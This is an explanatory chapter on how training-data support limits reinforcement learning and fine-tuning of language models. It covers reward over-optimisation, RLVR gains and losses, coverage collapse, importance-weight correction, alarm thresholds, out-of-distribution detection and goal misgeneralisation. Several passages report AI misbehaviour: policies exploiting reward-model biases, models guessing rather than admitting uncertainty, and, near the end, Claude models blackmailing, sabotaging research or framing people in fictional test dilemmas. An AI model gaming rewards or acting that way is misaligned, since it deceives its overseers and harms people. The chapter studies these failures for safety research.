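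A systematic error can cause a decline without any gap in support. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, where the reward is 0.6 × true quality + 0.4 × an irrelevant feature. Suppose only response C has that feature. RLHF then multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

| Response | True quality | Reward | Starting probability | With λ = 0.1 | With λ = 0.02 |
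|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average true quality | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Quality rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, as in the experiments. Response C is rare, but it is inside the ε-support at ε = 0.01, and a large sample from the starting model would include many copies of it.

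Similar errors occur in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from its training data to overrate apologies. The policy exploited this error until training collapsed. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers deliberately biased a language-model judge, for example towards responses that praise themselves. Policies learned to exploit the bias in most settings but not in two others, possibly because the favoured behaviour was too rare for training to find it.

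Over-optimisation also occurs when a judge scores responses against a written list of criteria, where there is no preference data set for the policy to move outside. In a medical example from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

If missing data were the main cause, adding examples of the exploited behaviour should help. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tried this with a model for clinical counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). No program can check answers in that field as it can in mathematics. They identified behaviours that an earlier policy had exploited and added about 15,000 pairs of replies to the reward model's original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply showed none of those behaviours and the rejected reply showed at least one.

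Training against the new reward model produced the same rise and fall in quality, and most of the exploited behaviours were new. The retrained reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original, so test accuracy didn't reveal the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. Missing support could still be the cause, because the new behaviours may lie in other gaps in the data. Estimating β for those behaviours from the enlarged data would help show whether they do.

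Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that another language model wrote during training whenever it detected a suspicious pattern. Late in training, average quality on a counselling benchmark was 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 with the reward model alone. One of the patterns was starting replies with "Okay". Without the penalties, this rose from almost none of the replies to about 60%. No single such reply is unusual, so a check on individual replies could pass them all. Detecting the pattern requires comparing how often it occurs across many replies.

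## How reinforcement learning moves a language model away from its starting point

For mathematics, programming and some other tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a checker, a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs code through tests. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A checker can score unusual responses without extrapolating. The question about support is then whether training leads the model to correct answers that the starting model would practically never give, or only makes the answers it already gave more frequent.

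The two possibilities are harder to separate than they sound. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, work out what ideal training with a checker and a KL penalty would do. If the starting model solves a problem with probability c, the trained model solves it with probability

wc / (1 − c + wc)

where w is above 1 and grows as the penalty gets weaker. With c = 0.1% and w = 100, the probability rises to 9.1%. Training has only made an existing answer more frequent, but a success that used to take about 1,000 attempts now takes about 11. The formula also implies that ideal training never makes a problem harder to solve. Actual training does.

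### Counting gained and lost questions

Wu and colleagues compare a trained model with its starting model on the same questions. They sample many responses per question from each model and count a question as solved if at least one response is correct. The questions a model solves form its *empirical support*. A question is preserved if both models solve it, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the starting model does.

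| Trained model | Samples per question (maths / other) | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
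| OLMo-2-1B | 256 / none | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Training made single attempts more reliable, but for every model, the questions it no longer solved outnumbered those it newly solved. ProRL's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, it solved 96% at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt and its starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and its starting model solved 40%.

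Some of these differences could be due to chance, since even two identical models would solve slightly different sets of questions. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Phi4's 16 gains and 23 losses would occur about a third of the time. ProRL's 36 gains and 163 losses are far too uneven to be due to chance. The evidence for a net loss is therefore strong for some models but weak for others. None of the models in the table has more than 14 billion parameters.

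The effect of training also depends on the method. Wu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics data in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example solutions. With 256 attempts per question, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of questions solved on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On one of them, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved more questions than the fine-tuned model with a single attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but fewer with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%).

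### What zero successes can show

If a model fails k times out of k, its chance of success could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

This limit is about 1.2% for 256 samples, 0.3% for 1,000 and 0.04% for 8,192. The same calculation gave a limit of 3% for the clinic's 100 severe patients. Never seeing an answer in 1,000 samples is therefore evidence about ε-support, with ε around 0.3%. It doesn't show that the starting model can't produce the answer. No number of samples could show that, because softmax probabilities are never zero.

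The checker accepts a correct answer in any wording, so the success rate gives the total probability of all correct wordings, and it is no longer necessary to list them.

The number of attempts sampled can change whether a problem appears newly solvable after reinforcement learning. On graph-colouring problems with 20 vertices, ProRL solved 88% on the first attempt and its starting model solved none. The starting model solved 41% within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. A study that stopped at 1,024 would have counted nearly 60% of the problems as gained, although the starting model could solve most of them with more attempts.

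With enough attempts, a model can also succeed by guessing. If the correct answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the checker looks only at the final answer, a model that guesses at random has a more than 99.9% chance of being right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such false successes can affect their counts. They also found that training concentrates a model's final answers on fewer possibilities, so the starting model may have answered some of the "lost" questions correctly only by guessing.

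### Evidence that training adds solutions

On a few tasks, the trained model, ProRL, stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. On one of these, boxnet, the starting model solved 34.5% of problems within 16,384 attempts, while ProRL solved 36.6% within 1,024 and 49.2% within 16,384. One explanation they suggest is that the starting model can do each step of such tasks but rarely gets every step right in one response. Another is that training teaches the answer format, since ProRL had trained on data from the same collection of tasks. They corrected many formatting errors before scoring, which reduces that effect but may not remove it.

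Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, review the wider debate. Several of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*. They describe studies in which a trained model's advantage shrinks once the starting model gets as many attempts, but also three kinds of evidence for new abilities:

- ProRL's developers report solutions that sampling from the starting model does not reach, after unusually long training. The largest gains were on tasks where the starting model struggled.
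- Ordinary training tends to reinforce correct answers that are already probable. Giving extra reward to improbable correct answers, and training for longer, improved results on theorem proving when the model had many attempts.
- Training often looks more beneficial when a success requires valid reasoning as well as the right final answer, which would exclude many lucky guesses.

Both sides can be right about ProRL, because a model can gain solutions on a few tasks and lose more on others. Total accuracy at a single budget would not show this, so the comparison needs equal budgets and separate counts of gains and losses.

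Training can also change how a model handles questions it can't answer. If a checker gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing is the better choice. In a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, left 81. R1's accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was modest. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning produced similar drops in the number of unanswered questions in smaller models, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

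### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, a paper from November 2026, prove that training can make the best answer extremely rare even while the average reward rises. They study the basic policy-gradient method, which changes each answer's logit (its score before the softmax) by

learning rate × probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

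An example with one best answer, one that is nearly as good and thousands of bad ones shows how this can happen:

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Reward minus average | Change in logit ÷ learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 20% | 0.325 | 0.065 |
| Second best | 0.95 | 50% | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Bad answers | 0 | 30% in total | −0.675 | almost 0 for each |

The second-best answer's logit rises about twice as fast because the model gives that answer more often. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the best answer's probability falls even though its logit also rises. If the updates are small, the average reward climbs steadily from 0.675 to about 0.95, while the best answer's probability falls to about 1 in 24,000. At a learning rate of 0.2, that probability takes more than a million updates to reach its low, and only then starts to recover. A sample of 20 responses from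 the starting model would have included the best answer 99% of the time.

The collapse is this severe because the two rewards are so close. If the second-best answer had a reward of 0.9, the best answer's probability would fall only to about 6%.

Huang and colleagues show that training can make the best answer very unlikely before the model learns to give it, which they call *coverage collapse*. For any small ε, they construct a problem where the starting model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, but that probability must fall to roughly exp(−1/√ε), up to a constant in the exponent, before the policy stays within ε of the best possible reward. The proof uses exact gradients, so the collapse is not caused by unlucky samples. It does not show how common such problems are in practice.

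A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within ε of the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has become very rare.

### Resetting the reference model

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose using a strong penalty but regularly replacing the reference model with the latest policy. In the ideal case, each round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results. A smaller η means a stronger penalty. With η = 1, the probability of the best answer in the example rises from 20% to 25% after one round, 40% after ten and 83% after fifty. With a fixed reference and the same penalty, it would stay at 25%.

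If training solves each round accurately enough, then for most prompts, every policy along the way provably gives the best answers at least half as often as the starting model did. The full guarantees on the number of training steps mostly assume a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed, but in real training these features change.

ProRL periodically reset its reference model during training and still lost solutions to 163 questions, so resets alone don't preserve every solution. Without a matching run that kept the reference model fixed, we can't tell whether the resets reduced that number.

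### Two programs, two probabilities

Real training also estimates gradients from samples, and the program that generates the samples gives tokens slightly different probabilities from the program that computes the gradients. This makes the sampling program the behaviour policy and the training program the target policy, even when the developer intended them to be identical.

Zhong, Ling and colleagues isolated the effect in May 2026 in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. They attribute the mismatch to the training and inference programs using different code for the same operations and adding numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Even the number of responses processed together can change that order. The average difference in a token's log probability was small, but the largest in a batch could approach 1,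 a probability ratio of about 2.7.

Researchers built a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model once with it and once with a standard sampling program. With the standard program, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With matching probabilities, the score kept improving and reached 0.534. Nothing else differed between the runs, so a mismatch between sampling and training probabilities can ruin training on its own.

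### Capping and masking the weights

Developers can correct for the mismatch by weighting each token by the training program's probability divided by the sampling program's. Suppose that one token in a 500-token response has a probability of 0.30 in the training program and 0.10 in the sampling program. Its weight is 3. If each of the other 499 tokens has a weight of 1.002, the weight of the whole response is

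3 × 1.002⁴⁹⁹ ≈ 8.1

A few large weights can dominate an update, so developers limit them. *Truncated importance sampling* caps a weight, as truncation does in causal inference, while *masked importance sampling* drops the case, as trimming does. With a limit of 2:

| | Each token separately | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The unusual token gets a weight of 2, and the others keep theirs | The response gets a weight of 2 |
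| Masking | The unusual token doesn't contribute to the update | The response doesn't contribute to the update |

Limiting each token separately can miss small differences that add up over a response, while masking a whole response may discard hundreds of useful tokens. Zhong and colleagues came closest to the results of their exact program when they combined the two, applying a cap of 2 to each token and rejecting responses whose total mismatch was too large.

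### Which limit works

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) identifies another source of large weights in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many component networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which components process a token, and this can sharply change the resulting probabilities.

The paper proposes a cap that gets tighter as the training program's probability p for the token rises:

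cap = 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p)

For the token with p = 0.30, the cap is 2.61, while at p = 0.95 it is about 1.12. Numerical differences affect improbable tokens most, so a weight of 2 is less suspicious for them than for probable ones. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after training on school mathematics problems:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
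| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap of 2 per token | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masking per token | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Cap per response | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Masking per response | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| Cap that depends on p | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The new cap had the highest average for all three models, but it beat the next best method by less than 1 percentage point, with three runs per method. Where a cap applies matters more than how many tokens it affects. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a fixed cap of 1.13 changed about as many tokens as the new cap, but the average score fell to 8.9%.

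In October 2026, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the right correction also depends on the source of the mismatch. They split the logarithm of each weight into two parts:

log(current trainer / sampler) = log(current trainer / trainer with the sampler's parameters) + log(trainer with the sampler's parameters / sampler)

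The last term is the numerical difference between the programs, which stayed roughly constant during training. The term before it is the *policy lag*, which arises when the sampling program keeps using old parameters while training continues. Each update increases the lag, which biases the next update.

A cap of 2 worked well for the numerical difference. With this cap, a small model whose sampling program used low-precision arithmetic reached 43.2% accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, compared with 46.5% for training without a mismatch. When the sampling program used old parameters instead, accuracy was only 20.9%.

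In a larger model, the capped method began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size (ESS) of the weights dropped below half the batch. Li and colleagues therefore copy the current parameters to the sampling program whenever the ESS of the lag part falls below half the batch. With this rule and separate corrections for the two parts, accuracy after 40 steps was 51.9%, compared with 0.5% for the capped weights and 57.6% for training without a mismatch. In this setting, ESS can be used to detect problems during training as well as to diagnose them afterwards.

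Without the copying step, two of three runs collapsed. The usual KL comparison did not detect the collapses because it used text from the outdated sampling program. In the trained model's own responses, tokens to which the starting model gave a probability below 0.001 accounted for at most 14% of the KL divergence from the starting model before the collapses and about 90% when they happened. Two collapses are too few to set a reliable alarm threshold, but they show why a check for unsupported tokens should use text that the current policy writes.

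## Setting an alarm threshold, and the failures that support checks miss

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if unsupported interactions are rare. Imagine a service that handles 100,000 interactions a day, of which 500 are outside the support of its training data. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Suppose also that 20% of unsupported interactions and 0.1% of supported ones go wrong:

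| | Interactions | Flagged | Failures | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 500 | 450 | 100 | 90 |
| Supported | 99,500 | 4,975 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,425 | 200 | 95 |

Only 8% of the alarms are for unsupported interactions, and fewer than 2% are for failures. The last column assumes that, within each group, the detector flags failures and successes equally often. The alarms are still useful, because reviewing 5,425 randomly chosen interactions would catch only about 11 failures. But even a perfect support detector would catch only 100 of the 200 failures, because the other 100 occur in supported interactions.

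### Choosing a threshold from costs

A higher threshold produces fewer alarms but misses more failures. The next table assumes that the detector's scores are normally distributed in both groups, with the same spread and with means far enough apart to give the 90% and 5% above.

| Supported interactions flagged | Unsupported interactions flagged | Alarms per day | Failures caught | Extra reviews per extra failure caught |
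|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 317 | 44 | 7 |
| 1% | 73% | 1,358 | 74 | 35 |
| 5% | 90% | 5,425 | 95 | 190 |
| 20% | 98% | 20,391 | 118 | 650 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with no reviews. Suppose a review costs $4 and always prevents the failure, while a missed failure costs $400, as much as 100 reviews. Going from 0.1% to 1% is then worthwhile, but going from 1% to 5% is not. The average cost is misleading here. At 5%, the service pays for 57 reviews per failure caught, which is below the break-even point of 100, but it could catch most of those failures with a quarter of the reviews.

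The general rule is to review an interaction if

probability of failure, given the score × cost of a missed failure > cost of a review

In this service, the probability of failure is always between 0.1% and 20%. If a failure costs less than 5 times as much as a review, no review is worthwhile. If it costs more than 1,000 times as much, the service should review everything. Conformal calibration does not factor in the cost of a failure.

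The operator has to review some unflagged interactions as well as flagged ones to measure both failure rates. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one failure, so a precise estimate takes many reviews.

### What each response costs

An alarm can lead to several responses:

| Response | Effect on the current interaction | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | None, but the record can help later | Storage, and perhaps a later review |
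| Ask a question | The answer may prevent a failure | A short interruption |
| Hand it over | An expert decides | The expert's time and a delay |
| Refuse | The policy does nothing | The user gets no help |

Refusing at every alarm, which is a form of trimming, would be a poor choice for the service. Of the 5,425 flagged interactions, 5,330 would have gone well, so the service would withhold 56 good responses for each failure it prevented. Refusing can also cause harm, for example if a patient urgently needs to know what to do about a dog that has eaten heart tablets.

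Reviewing all 5,425 flagged interactions a day at two minutes each would take 181 hours, or about 23 eight-hour shifts. The reviewers may also get tired. If they overlook one failure in five, the alarms prevent 76 failures instead of 95. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most methods for deciding when to defer to an expert assume that the expert's reliability never changes. Their method also uses the expert's recent record, and in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech it adapted to changes in reliability better than earlier methods.

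Asking an expert a question can work better than handing over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) proves that in some problems, choosing between the model's answer and the expert's can't improve expected accuracy, and proposes using the expert's feedback as an extra input to the model. For example, the answer to a patient's question might depend on both a drug interaction that only the model would detect and a kidney problem that only the doctor knows about. Neither could answer reliably alone, but the model could if the doctor supplied the information about the kidneys. In longer tasks, an agent can also hand over control temporarily. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents in unfamiliar environments, lets an agent give control to an expert and later request it back.

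### Unsure, far away or outside the data

All this assumes that the detector's score measures support. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores measure something else. They mainly study image classifiers, where detectors score a new image by the classifier's uncertainty about its label or by the distance between its features and those of the training images.

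Distance fails when the classifier never learned the features that distinguish new inputs from its training data. One network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its training never required it to tell dogs from cats, so the two had almost the same features. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs, barely better than guessing.

Uncertainty can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, so a classifier may be unsure which label to give even though it trained on similar photographs. Uncertainty scores separated these multi-object photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 models, at thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, uncertainty scores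 missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. With a detector that missed 60%, the imagined service would still get 5,175 alarms a day but catch only 45 failures.

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies:

- Larger networks helped, but slowly. To estimate the best possible result, the researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from a very large network, its AUROC on a difficult set was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. (A nonlinear classifier might close part of that gap.)
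- Using only the most informative features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for other kinds.
- Adding an "anything else" category worked only for things like the examples in it. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then put bottles and cans in that category, but often not hamsters or mice.
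- Disagreement between models became less useful as the amount of familiar data grew. With unlimited data, the models would agree on everything familiar and could agree on unfamiliar images too, although such images would still exist.

This last result is a warning about the disagreement rule that worked well for Jesson and colleagues.

The researchers also criticise scores based on the density p(x) of the training data. Whether x comes from a different source depends on a ratio:

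p(x | different source) / p(x)

Suppose familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar values, so a density score is the same for both. But 2 is about 7 times as likely among unfamiliar values as among familiar ones, while −2 is only about 1/400 as likely. Even with the exact density, the score has an AUROC of 0.86, while flagging high values gives 0.92. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet features, where detection steadily improved as they made a density model fit the familiar data less well.

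This objection is weaker if the aim is to measure support. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare in the data, so the data provide equally little evidence about both, wherever a new value comes from. A more relevant weakness here is that density scores depend on the measurement scale. For example, recording a laboratory result on a logarithmic scale can change which patients appear rare.

An alarm that wrongly flags an input as outside the training support can still catch a failure. For example, a classifier with low confidence on a photograph of several objects may well choose the wrong one, and a reviewer could correct the error.

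### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

Some failures involve neither hesitation nor obviously strange input. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes *goal misgeneralisation*, in which agents keep their skills in a new environment but appear to pursue a different goal from the one their training rewarded.

Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the training data could not show which was the goal.

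Every element of the changed level, including the coin, the platforms and the wall, appeared in training. Only the combination is new, as with severe patients on drug B, so checking each element separately would reveal nothing wrong. A propensity check could easily pass the agent's actions too, because moving right was common in training. Counting how often the coin appeared at each position would reveal the gap immediately, but someone would first have to think of treating the coin's position as a variable.

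Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralisation much less common.

Agents failed in similar ways in other games. In one maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, but its training data didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, and when keys outnumbered chests, it still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests.

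### Asking a mentor for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. The researchers trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and another on levels with the coin in random places. The second agent was the mentor, supplying an action whenever the first asked. They ran each method on 1,000 changed levels. Because the burden of asking varies so much between applications, they left it out of the reward and compared methods at the same frequency of requests.

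The first five scores tested were based on the agent's action probabilities. For example, the agent asked for help if its chosen action had a low probability, or if its probabilities had high entropy. The agent did better with any of the five than with no help, and there were no significant differences between them. But it asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

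Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of these scores, and about as well as an anomaly detector that used either the screen or the agent's internal features. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because many came early, before the agent had made a mistake. Any alarm therefore needs to do better than the same number of random checks, as the one in the imagined service does.

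By the end of training, the agent's own policy is close to the behaviour policy that produced its latest training data, so asking for help when the chosen action has a low probability is similar to a propensity check, which tests whether β(a|s) is below ε. Asking this way was worse here than asking at random.

To find out how much better an alarm could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies on the changed levels themselves. These policies decided at each step whether to use the agent's action or the mentor's:

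| What the policy could see | Asked for help when the coin was present | Asked for help when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

Both did far better than every other method. However, the policy that relied on the agent's features learned to ask for help near ledges, where the agent tended to need it for jumps, and ignored the coin's position. This suggests that the features contain no information about the coin. As with the dogs and cats, training had not required the agent to represent the difference. If the features do lack this information, no threshold will make an alarm based on them respond to a misplaced coin.

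An alarm based on the screen can at least detect the coin, but the screen-based anomaly detector did only slightly better than the action probabilities. The researchers suggest this is because the coin takes up too few pixels. They tested only one game and one training algorithm, so other agents may represent more of what they see.

### When unfamiliar situations go well

An alarm can correctly detect an unfamiliar situation and still be unnecessary, as when the cleaning robot succeeded with a towel of a new colour. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a model to handle mild changes, such as scans from a different hospital, rather than flag them.

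Improving detection can even make a model less accurate. In outlier exposure, developers train a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most kinds of new object but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar objects in an altered form.

### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training aims to make a language model behave acceptably, and developers can't train on every situation it will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how well such training carries over at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training:

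| Extra training data | Similar to the test? | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 22% |
| The model behaves well in its own dilemma | Yes | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | Yes | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | Yes | 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | No | 3 million | About 1% |

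A support check would rank these datasets in the wrong order. It would pass the model trained on thousands of dilemmas very similar to the test cases, even though that model misbehaved 15% of the time, and flag the model trained only on conversations in which it gave advice, which misbehaved about 1% of the time.

The quality of the example responses mattered more than similarity. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Both versions of the data contained the same kind of situations, so a check that compared situations would not detect the difference.

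Training on cases like the test also made the test less informative, because it lowered the misalignment rate in the test without reducing misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on cases like the test.

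Gaps in the data were still a clue to the original problem. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its alignment data consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, but in the test dilemmas the model acted through tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that this gap largely caused the misbehaviour, and that where alignment data are sparse, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Comparing the alignment data with the intended use would have revealed the lack of tools in advance.

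Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training often generalises poorly. For example, attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affected only a narrow range of contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some training carried over to very different situations and some barely worked on similar ones. An unfamiliar situation flagged by a support check is therefore a good reason to run more tests, even if the model has behaved well in every familiar one.

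In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on larger models. All ten problems already had public tests, so the study is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to measure.

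Comparing situations with the fine-tuning data alone can't predict how far training will generalize. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values, but a check against the fine-tuning data would flag the same situations for both.

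The value of an alarm also depends on how well the model generalises. Suppose better training cuts the failure rate for unsupported interactions in the imagined service from 20% to 1%. The detector would still raise 5,425 alarms a day but would catch about 9 failures instead of 95. If a failure still cost as much as 100 reviews, reviewing alarms would no longer be worthwhile at any threshold. The operator could not detect this change from the number of alarms, and would have to measure the failure rates again after each round of training.
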